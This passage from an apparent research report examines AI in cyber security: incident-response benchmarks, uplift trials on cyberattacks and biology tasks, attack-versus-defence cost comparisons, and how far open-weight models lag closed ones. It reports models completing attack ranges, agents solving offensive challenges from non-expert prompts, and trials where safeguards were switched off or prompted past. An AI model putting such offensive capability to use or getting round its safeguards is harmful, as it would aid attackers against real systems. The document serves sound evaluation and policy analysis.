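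A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns partial credit for each earlier step on the trail that it names: 0.4 for the last step before the answer, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606, compared with 0.293 for the much older GPT-4o. Opus 4.5 therefore answered at most 61% of the questions correctly, and its success rate could be lower because partial credit adds up. On long enough trails, an agent that always named the last three steps before the answer, but never the answer itself, would average 0.624, which is higher than any model tested.

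Real investigations involve many connected questions. Jajodia and colleagues used 25 incidents from training exercises for security analysts, with a total of 229 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an average of 82% of the questions in each incident, and answered every question in eight of the 25. If it had an independent 82% chance of answering each question, with about nine questions per incident, it would have fully solved only about four. Its mistakes were concentrated in some of the incidents, partly because later questions often depended on earlier ones. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious file can't answer questions about its contents.

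Some newer models score far higher on an older exercise. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 31 questions from a public competition run by Splunk, a log-analysis software company, then repeated the test without giving the models any logs or tools.

| Model | Question only | No logs, but earlier answers supplied | With logs and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 62% | 81% |
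| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 77% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 39% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15% | 20% | 88% |

Three of these models earned at least half the points without any evidence, most likely because the competition is old and its answers are public. In the full test, models also received the answers to earlier questions where a question depended on them, so the middle column is the fairest comparison. Access to the logs added 19 points to Opus 4.8's score and 68 to Fable 5's. A model that already scores well without the logs has less room to improve, so Fable's larger gain doesn't show that it is the better investigator. But because Opus earned most of its points without the logs, its 94% is weak evidence of how it would handle a new incident.

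### Getting the service running again

*SecRespond* tests investigation and clean-up together, because an investigation is of limited use if the intruder can come back. Wang and colleagues carried out real attacks on ten cloud machines and saved a copy of each machine's disk. An agent gets the copy, along with a security product's alerts and scan results, and has to report what happened and write a clean-up plan. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions could trigger an alert, so the agent has to search for the rest.

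The researchers divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, each with a score for detection and another for planning. All 23 models were better at detection than at planning. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average, with 79% for detection and 66% for planning, while GPT-5.5 scored 71% and 36%. No model found and fixed everything in any of the ten cases.

Most of the planning failures were omissions. The models usually began with the right action, such as stopping a malicious program or deleting a file, but often left out changing the stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's connection or checking that the business service still worked after the clean-up. They were also worse at finding the mechanisms that let an intruder return after a restart than at finding the malicious files and programs. The visible problem would be gone, so the owner might wrongly think the incident was over.

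Opus 4.7's first place depends on how refusals are counted. It refused every attempt at one of ten cases, which involved a self-spreading program, and Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine. If they had counted the refusal as zero, Opus 4.7 would have ranked seventh. Leaving the case out is reasonable for measuring what a model knows, but a refusal doesn't help a company in the middle of such an attack, so defenders should probably look at both averages.

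The three language models that marked the reports were also among the models under test. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of any one judge's preferences but would not remove a shared error, such as the trust in impressive labels that Malacaria and Zhang found. More importantly, a good mark does not show that the plan works. The disk copy is read-only, so the agent never restarts a service or discovers that its clean-up has broken something. A test of restoration would have to carry out the plan on a running system, then check that the service works and that the attacker's way back in is gone.

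### What changes in a plant

Each of these jobs becomes harder to do, and to score, when the computers control machinery. A correct patch may have to wait for the next scheduled shutdown, and the flaw remains open until then. In the meantime, a temporary measure may help, such as restricting which machines can reach the vulnerable one. Scores on tests such as *PatchBench* depend only on the final code, so a model would get no credit for suggesting such a measure.

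A bad patch can also do more damage in a controller than in office software. A patch that stops a crash but silently produces wrong results might corrupt a web page in an office, but in a controller it could give a pump the wrong water level to act on. Checking such a patch properly requires a running process as well as the software, so a hardware-in-the-loop test is well suited to it.

Searching for weaknesses is risky for the same reason. AISI could let an agent probe its platform because it had a separate copy with no real users. An agent probing a working plant could cause the kind of accident that routine scans have caused. A plant without a realistic test copy may have to limit models to reading configuration files and recorded traffic.

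False alarms matter most when the response is automatic. In the earlier example, there were 9,999 false alerts and 99 real ones, or 101 false alerts for every real one. Responding automatically to every alert is worthwhile only if stopping a real attack prevents more than 101 times the harm caused by an unnecessary response. In an office, where the response might be to log someone out for ten minutes, this could easily be true. It is much less likely if the response is to disconnect a controller or stop a production line. Suddenly stopping some processes can be dangerous, and so can disconnecting the operators' screens. Failing to respond to a real attack can also injure people, so a test needs to report missed attacks and unnecessary stoppages separately, rather than combining them into a single accuracy score.

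Published tests cover some parts of this work. Some of CritBench's file tasks are defensive, and two of the networks in Malacaria and Zhang's planning tests had an industrial part. Jajodia and colleagues included one exercise about a compromised industrial device, which they rated hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now old, each answered four of its ten questions. Ten questions about one device are too few to show whether models are worse at industrial investigations than at others, especially since both models also did poorly on some of the office exercises.

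None of these tests has a model respond to an attack while a physical process is running, so they can't show whether it would stop the attacker in time or whether it would shut down a healthy plant. PLCBench already has most of the equipment for such a test. If a defending agent were added, PLCBench's record of the simulated process would show how long the process spent in a harmful state and how long it stood idle unnecessarily. Runs with no attack would be just as important, because they would show how often the defender itself causes damage.

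## How much does a model add to what a person can already do?

Most tests of attack and defence score a model's own work. An uplift trial gives similar people the same task, some with the model and some without it, and compares their results:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without the model.

A 60% completion rate with a model's help is a large improvement if only 10% of people would have completed the task without it, and no improvement if 60% would have.

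### Who gets the model

The standard way to make the two groups comparable is to assign people at random. Neither the participants nor the researchers choose who gets the model, so on average the groups should be similar in skill, motivation and anything else that affects the result.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 958 human-only teams in the NeuroGrid hacking contest with 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. But teams chose which kind to register as, and people who can set up an agent for a contest may be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant. Those differences could explain part of the 27-point gap.

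Reports of the contest disagree about who benefited. Help Net Security reports that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. They may disagree partly because a team's rank is a result of the contest, so using AI can change it. Researchers comparing skill levels need to measure skill before the task starts. Hack The Box, the training company that ran the contest, presented the results to security chiefs as *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, but a comparison of self-selected teams can't support advice that strong.

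The order of tasks can also distort the results. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's researchers had novices and experts attempt one attack exercise with only the internet, then a different one with a language model. Novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, but the difference in completion rates was not statistically significant. Because participants always used the model second, practice could have produced the whole increase, or tiredness could have hidden a larger one.

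In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), each of 44 programmers did one task with an AI assistant and a different one without it. Four groups of 11 covered the possible orders, so practice and tiredness should have affected both conditions about equally.

Balancing the order in which people work with and without a model can't prevent them from learning from it. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 people looked for phishing emails or network intrusions. With a model's help, they raised fewer false alarms on the emails and missed fewer attacks on the network. They also showed a learning effect when they went from working with the model to working alone. People who use the model first may therefore carry some of its benefit into the unaided task, which makes the measured uplift too small. Having each person work only with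 the model or only without it avoids this problem but requires more people.

### What the control group may use

A model's measured uplift depends on whether the control group has the internet, a professional's ordinary tools or an older model. Suppose 10% of people complete a task with the internet, 25% with last year's model and 30% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points compared with the internet and five compared with last year's model.

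A developer deciding whether to release the new model mainly needs the smaller figure, the gain over the old model, provided the old model will stay available. If the old model is open-weight, nobody can withdraw it. A government asking how much language models have changed the threat overall needs the larger figure, the gain over having no language model. For professionals, a control group with only internet access would be unrealistic, since they normally also have scanners, scripts and colleagues.

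The effect of a model also depends on when people get access to it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested this with 527 non-experts who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks as a paper exercise. One group had only public tools, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise the plan. In at least one domain, the model had opposite effects on new plans and revised ones. An experienced attacker or defender usually has a plan already, so a trial in which everyone starts without one may be a poor guide to how the model would affect them.

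Gupta and colleagues also decided beforehand what would count as material uplift. A difference had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, both for new plans and for revisions. Only the radiological domain met that standard, and it no longer did after the developer added safeguards. Setting the threshold in advance prevents researchers from defining "material" after they have seen the results.

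### The main trial in cyber security

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a randomised trial of skill at cyberattacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and its challenges included three complete attack chains.

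The differences in completion rates with and without AI were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, even with AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and five points higher among participants with a technical background.

An insignificant result is not evidence that the effect is zero. Suppose there were 40 novices in each group, and 30% completed the chain without AI and 48% with it. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be

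1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 40) ≈ 21 percentage points.

The true effect could then be anything from slightly negative to almost 40 points. A trial would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 18 points. The group sizes and completion rates here are assumptions, but they show why a trial of 157 people can miss an important effect.

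Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills or the motivation to continue. If this also happens outside a trial, a model could lead more people to attempt attacks. A trial cannot measure that effect, because the researchers recruit the participants and assign the task.

Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant. Because the comparison includes only people who finished, the groups are also no longer truly randomised. If AI helps slower people finish when they otherwise would not have, they lower the AI group's average speed, and the comparison understates how much AI helps.

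Half of the participants with AI access had requests refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore tested models with at least some safeguards working, so its results reflect the risk from deployed models more than the models' full capability.

### Novices, professionals and teams

The difference between 18 points and five, if it is real, is a good reason to test novices and technical people separately. An average over both groups would depend mostly on how many of each the researchers recruited. Novices may gain most from explanations and working code, while professionals already have these and may gain mainly in speed. A test that counts only completions would miss that gain if the professionals would have finished without the model.

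An organised team can already ask its own specialists, so a model might add a lot if the team lacks a skill it needs, but nothing otherwise. To study this, researchers have to assign whole teams at random, which makes large samples expensive. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier RAND study that assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks on paper using either the internet alone or the internet and a model. It found no significant difference, but 15 teams were too few to detect anything but a very large one.

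Some studies of people in hacking contests have no suitable control group. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 competitors who all had the same AI assistant, so it can show how they used the assistant but not how they would have done without it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one novice who had an agentic tool with 29 competitors from the previous year, so the result could depend on whether that novice was an unusually quick or slow learner.

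### Professional testers and industrial systems

Comparisons between agents and professionals measure whether a model could replace a person, which is separate from uplift. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten professionals and several agents found weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Some versions of the researchers' own agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The agents raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces.

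The hourly price does not show whether the agent or the professionals cost less per real weakness found. The study also did not test professionals working with the agent. Together they might have done better than either alone, if the people had handled the graphical interfaces while the agent searched many machines at once.

No public trial appears to have compared people with and without a model in operational technology. The closest evidence comes from Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), who describe in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* how they entered an agent in a 48-hour industrial security competition with more than 1,000 teams. The agent briefly held first place and finished in the top ten. This is good evidence that it could analyse industrial malware and network traffic quickly, but it doesn't measure how much the agent would help a plant engineer.

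Industrial trials are feasible. In *Usability Study of Security Features in Programmable Logic Controllers* (2022), 19 people configured the security settings of a real Siemens controller. The study examined the controller's design and did not use AI, but a similar study could give half the participants a model.

### Two biology trials

Biology has better-developed uplift trials than industrial security, and two from 2026 reached very different results.

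*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based problems that took up to 13 hours. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did coding and other long tasks, and each worked only with or only without models. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

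That is a large effect, but six of the eight sets of problems relied on the same ten people, some participants had experience of testing models, and everyone knew which condition they were in. The only set without a gain was one where the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The internet-only group scored 58% on that set, and the group with models scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models' advantage on other problems came partly from finding such material. In an industrial trial, giving both groups the plant's manuals could reduce the measured uplift in the same way.

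Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran an eight-week trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and models. They blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, switched off the models' safety classifiers, and registered the main outcome in advance. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

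Only four of 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) without. But the group with models got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. In one of the individual tasks, growing cells, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, so the trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. Recording intermediate steps, as PLCBench does with its flags, still provided some information about progress when few people completed the full sequence.

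### Reading a rise from 5% to 17%

The gain in the computer-based study can sound modest or dramatic, depending on how one expresses it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 17% − 5% | 12 percentage points |
| Ratio | 17 / 5 | 3.4 |
| Odds ratio | (17/83) / (5/95) | About 3.9 |

The difference is the easiest measure for a policymaker to translate into consequences, because it means 12 more correct answers for every 100 attempted. The ratio of 3.4 sounds more alarming, but it doesn't show the starting point. A rise from 0.05% to 0.17% has the same ratio but adds only 12 successes in 10,000 attempts.

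The odds ratio compares the number of successes per failure with and without the model. Statisticians like it because it suits statistical models, but readers easily mistake it for a ratio of success rates. The two ratios are close when success is rare, but the difference grows as success becomes more common. If the success rate rises from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio is 4, though people succeed only 1.6 times as often.

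This confusion affects the study's headline figure. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as "4.16×" more accurate, but label the accompanying interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval. An odds ratio of 4.16 would correspond to a rise from 5% to about 18%, which fits their "over 17%", whereas multiplying 5% by 4.16 would give 21%. The figure is therefore almost certainly an odds ratio, and "about three and a half times as accurate" would be a safer summary. A report to policymakers should give both success rates so that readers can calculate the other measures.

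### Why the gain may not reach the laboratory

On a computer task, a person can ask the model for the answer and submit it, whereas in a laboratory a person still has to do physical work such as keeping cells alive. In the computer-based study, about 80% of the novices with models asked for direct answers, and models working alone often beat the people using them. Some of the measured uplift therefore probably came from people submitting the model's answers.

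Suppose success requires both a correct plan and the skill to carry it out. A model raises the share of people with a correct plan from 20% to 60%, but only one in ten of those people can do the practical work. A computer test would show a gain of 40 percentage points, while completion in the laboratory would rise from 2% to 6%. Both rates triple, but a laboratory trial with 77 people in each group would produce only about 1.5 and 4.6 successes on average, and the difference would usually not be statistically significant.

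Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the hands-on work done. The models' advice was a second obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the advice was often incorrect. A novice may not recognise a mistake that an expert would catch. Newer models gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

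Attacks on industrial systems fall somewhere between the two. An intruder on a network needs no laboratory technique, so the physical barrier is lower than in biology. But the attack still depends on the industrial process responding as planned, and a model's description of a pump may be wrong for the pump in that plant. An engineer repairing equipment after an attack needs hands-on skill, so the laboratory result may be a better guide to some kinds of defence than to attack.

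### When agents can do the task alone

The RAND trial tested people using chatbots, and agents made it outdated almost immediately. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real security knowledge. Participants with chatbots had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's models have since taken over a hardened network without help. If an agent needs only an objective, testing how well people use its advice seems irrelevant.

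The objection is strong for trials that give people only a chatbot. But the follow-up changed both the models and how they worked, so it can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting them act. One model also used progress an earlier model had left on a target, which saved time and money. Resetting the targets between runs would have made the comparison fairer.

People may still provide access, judgement and knowledge of the plant. Somebody has to obtain the agent, get past its safeguards and find a way to reach the target. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports the view of Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, that attackers who rely on AI make many mistakes and show little sign of being more sophisticated. Careless attackers are easier to notice, so this evidence may miss those who use AI well.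 *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams were faster in Hack The Box's benchmarks but that the top human team solved more challenges.

The need for plant knowledge is less certain. *AI in the Breach*, an account by the security company Dragos of a real intrusion at a water utility, describes how Claude recognised a server connected to industrial systems as an important target, although nobody had given it any industrial background. Recognising the server takes much less knowledge than predicting how the process behind it will respond, but one might still have expected the task to need a specialist.

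A trial could measure how much plant knowledge still has to come from people. Researchers could ask plant engineers and security specialists to diagnose and correct a disturbance in a simulated process. Half of each profession would work with an agent, and the agent would also attempt the task alone. If specialists with the agent did as well as engineers with it, the engineers' knowledge would no longer give them an advantage on that task. If the agent alone matched both, neither profession would add much. The trial would need about 40 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 60% within each profession. The total of 160 is three more than RAND recruited.

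## Can gains to attackers and to defenders be compared?

A government deciding how widely to allow access to a new model would like to know its net effect, which is what defenders gain minus what attackers gain. Subtracting attackers' test scores from defenders' would produce a number that means very little, even though both are percentages.

### Why the percentages do not subtract

The percentage of tasks a model completes depends on how hard the tasks are. If the designers of an attack test replaced the hardest quarter of its tasks with easy ones, every model would score higher, but attackers would have gained nothing.

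A common scale of difficulty would solve part of this problem. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a scale inspired by item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates task difficulty and test-taker ability together. In the UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, a rise of 400 points on this scale means the odds of solving a task are ten times as high. A model with a 50% chance at a task (odds of one to one) would rise to about 91% (ten to one). Researchers could put attack and defence tasks on one such scale if the same models attempted both. But 400-point gains in attack and defence wouldn't cancel out, because better odds of recognising a phishing email may prevent much less harm than better odds of taking over a network would cause.

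The two sides also need different numbers of successes. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of breaking into any one company and tries 50 of them. The chance of at least one success is 64%. If a model raises the 2% to 4%, that chance rises to 87%. Suppose a defender has to secure 100 machines and gets each one right 97% of the time. The chance of leaving no gap is about 5%. If a model raises the 97% to 99%, that chance rises to 37%. A two-point gain on each side's own test therefore raises the attacker's overall chance of success by about 23 points and the defender's by about 32.

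The common saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed everywhere, fairly describes getting in. Afterwards the positions are partly reversed, because the intruder has to take many actions and the defender may need to notice only one. If intruders have a 5% chance of being noticed at each of 32 steps, only 19% finish unseen. All these figures are invented and assume independent chances, but they show that the same score can matter a lot or a little depending on where in an attack it applies.

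### One scaffold and one budget

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik and colleagues tested attack and defence with the same scaffold and cost accounting, which removed some of the usual differences. For attack, agents used a command line and Python to attempt 39 Cybench challenges. For defence, they answered the 31 Splunk competition questions, together worth 10,300 points, about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. They could search the logs and make a few outside lookups, such as the registration history of a web domain. A wrong answer revealed a hint, which reduced the points for a later correct answer.

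Each model went through both sets three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, which covered the model's tokens and any paid lookups. Any attempt that exceeded the limit counted as a failure. The agents did not know about the limit.

| Model, with a $2.10 limit | Attack: success rate | Attack: published cost per solved challenge | Defence: share of points | Defence: published cost per 1,000 points |
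|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 81.0% | $6.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 86.4% | $1.45 | 73.0% | $5.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | $1.31 | 83.7% | $3.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | 93.9% | $2.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | $1.43 | 92.1% | $3.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | $0.42 | 91.4% | $4.70 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | – | 88.4% | $3.52 |

The published costs per success are probably three times too high. Opus 4.8's attack runs cost $94.58, but one pass through the 39 challenges could cost at most about $82 under the limit, so the total must cover all three passes. Kassianik and colleagues divided that total by the number of challenges solved in an average pass. On this reading, GPT-5.5 cost about 39 cents per success. The error affects every model equally, so it doesn't change the rankings.

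Of these seven models, GPT-5.5 came first on attack and sixth on defence, while Opus 4.8 came fourth on attack and first on defence. Attackers and defenders can each choose the model that suits them, so we should compare the gains from the best model available to each side, rather than the difference between one model's attack and defence scores. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on defence is uncertain. It is 12.8 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 27, and both models could answer many of the questions without seeing any logs.

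### Does cost change the ranking?

On attack, Kassianik and colleagues call V4 Flash the most cost-efficient model, at $1.03 per solved challenge. That figure comes from replaying its runs with a $0.80 limit, which lowered its success rate to 76.1%, but they compare it with GPT-5.5's $1.16 under the $2.10 limit. With the $0.80 limit, GPT-5.5 would still have solved about 91% of the challenges, presumably for less than $1.16 each, so it may well have been cheapest there too. Under the $2.10 limit, GPT-5.5 has the highest success rate and, excluding Sol, the lowest cost per solved challenge. Sol's few successes were cheap because it refused nearly all the other challenges.

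On defence, Opus 4.8 ranks first by both score and cost, but the order below it changes. Luna rises from fifth by score to second by cost, and GPT-5.5 falls to last. A company with thousands of incidents to investigate might reasonably choose Luna over Terra or Sol, provided the questions Luna missed were not the important ones.

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra spending helps attackers more reliably than defenders. When the spending limit rose from $0.80 to $2.10, Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points on attack and 2.6 on defence, but GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 on attack and 6.9 on defence. Each model gained least on the test where it already scored above 90% under the lower limit, so these differences could reflect how much room was left for improvement.

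V4 Flash is better evidence for the conclusion, because it had room to improve on both tests. It gained 10.3 points on attack and nothing on defence, and doubling the defence spending limit to $4.20 added less than a point. Some of its defensive runs hit a separate limit on the number of messages, which may have lowered its score. Results from one model on one old set of logs are weak evidence for a general rule about attack and defence.

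Refusals affected the scores much more than money did. Fable 5 refused every attack attempt, so its 0% doesn't measure its ability. Sol refused 106 of 117. Kassianik and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.6 tests after OpenAI had verified their account, and Sol's attack score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, while its defence score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. They caution that other things may have changed in the two weeks between the runs. Subtracting the attack score from the defence score would give Sol a defensive advantage of 82 points before verification and a disadvantage of 8 points after.

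The costs exclude the time analysts spend checking an agent's answers. This favours defence in the comparison, because a program can confirm a captured flag at once, while a person has to read an incident report before acting on it. The attack and defence tasks are also unrelated. BountyBench, which Kassianik and colleagues describe, has more closely matched tasks. Its agents detect, exploit and patch flaws in real software projects, and it values the flaws by the rewards companies pay for reporting them. This measures attack and defence in the same unit, dollars, but the reward for reporting a flaw may be far from the cost of the harm it could do.

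### Why attackers may be freer to use AI

Benchmarks let agents on both sides act without permission. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that real defenders do not have this freedom. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he starts from a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake: attackers face technical problems, while defenders face political ones.

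*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the argument that an attacker's work has a clear measure of success, because an exploit either works or fails, and automated tools do well with such signals. Defensive work often has no equivalent. Attackers can also tolerate failures, whereas defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect, and a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they wanted to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a mistake by its defenders that does the same.

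A model also cannot remove many of the obstacles to better defence. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, lists some of the NCSC's examples, such as getting money to replace an old server, finding a time to install patches and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break. If these cause most of the delay, a model that doubles a defender's benchmark score might hardly change a company's security.

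A mistaken defensive action can do more damage in a plant than in an office, which strengthens Chismon's case. But his premise that attackers get a clear signal of whether an attack worked is weaker in a plant. In PLCBench, agents often got a controller to accept a relevant command without bringing the process to the harmful state, and an intruder with poor readings from the process might not know whether it had reached that state.

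Requiring human approval slows defenders, but how much this matters depends on how long the attack takes. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took over five hours, so a ten-minute wait for approval would have mattered little. PLCBench runs, which began with the controller already within reach, averaged about half an hour, so the same wait would take up about a third of that time. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), writing about energy systems and smart grids, propose "bounded autonomy rooted in human judgment" with explicit thresholds for escalation. This could mean deciding in advance which actions an agent may take alone.

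Chismon still recommends that defenders use AI, starting with low-risk tasks such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC offers five criteria for judging the risk of automating an action: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Logging one office worker out would probably pass all five, but stopping a production line could fail most of them, including reversibility if the stoppage spoils the batch.

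Chismon's own agency, the NCSC, is more ambitious about the longer term. Computer Weekly reports that it envisages pairs of attacking and defending agents that find weaknesses and protect against them, without necessarily needing human intervention. Chismon accepts that nobody has yet made such actions safe enough. His claim is best read as a description of 2026, and how long it stays true depends on whether researchers can do so.

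### What owners can do that intruders cannot

People have also long argued that defenders have the advantage. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviewed the literature and found nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Three of the defenders' potential advantages are directly relevant to language models.

First, the owner of a system can see its source code, settings and records, which most intruders have to discover. AISI used this advantage when it reviewed its own cloud platform. Second, a developer can test software before release, when attackers cannot yet target it. If a model finds 90% of the flaws that a similar model would later find for attackers, the developer can remove most of them before anyone is at risk. Third, a developer can fix a flaw once for every customer, whereas an attacker usually has to break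 into each target separately. A $1,000 search that protects 10,000 companies costs ten cents per company.

These advantages come from work on code and test copies, where a mistake doesn't interrupt any service and success is often clear, so Chismon's argument applies much less. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists hardening systems among the ways AI could help defenders. There were signs of something like this in 2026. Martin reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks, although by November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in attacks that used AI.

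A patch protects only the people who install it, and in the meantime it can show attackers where the flaw is. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* describes a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A cloud provider can install a fix almost immediately, but an industrial plant may not install it until the next shutdown.

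Plant owners lack some of the other advantages too. They often buy controllers whose code they cannot read, and few can test a change on an accurate copy of the process. The equipment vendor has the code and could use a model to analyse it, so much of the defensive gain in industry may depend on vendors, including whether they still support 15-year-old equipment.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

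If defenders get a new capability before attackers do, they can use it to find and fix flaws first. Developers can restrict access to a closed model, but they can't restrict access to its capabilities once an equally capable open-weight model is released. AISI describes the time between the two releases as a window to prepare.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months. It paired each open-weight model with a closed model that performed similarly and counted the months between their releases. The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, and AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than single tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag could be somewhat shorter.

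Other measures give similar lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can.

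The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows how much the answer depends on the measure. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI / CAISI published their results a week later, shortly before the weights were due to become public. They tested the model on *The Last Ones* and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. A model earns credit on ExploitBench for each stage towards a complete exploit.

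| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench flaws taken to the most serious stage | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| *The Last Ones*: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| *The Last Ones*: complete attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 completed about as many steps on average in *The Last Ones* as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It also completed the whole range once, only three months after AISI had reported the first completion by any model. But it never reached the most serious stage of ExploitBench, running the attacker's own code, so it had not caught up on that measure. Defenders worried about weakly protected office networks therefore had less time to prepare than those worried about new browser exploits.

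K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work. The assessors had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap between the models the public could use was smaller than the gap in the table. The assessment was preliminary, and K3's position on the common difficulty scale is based only on ExploitBench.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, narrowed the gap in capability. Moonshot said when it introduced the model in October that it had reduced the model's attack abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) nevertheless found it level with Mythos 5, a closed model from June. On a small company network, it completed three of ten attacks, compared with two for Mythos 5, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK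 tests find* (2026). Each success cost about $42. Moonshot's changes may still have had some effect, since nobody outside the company knows how the model would have done without them.

The lag is four months if counted from June to October, or five if counted to November, when Moonshot published the weights. Neither model solved Zero Energy, which the two Astra models had. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach capabilities similar to those of today's closed frontier models in 2027.

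### Is that long enough to make repairs?

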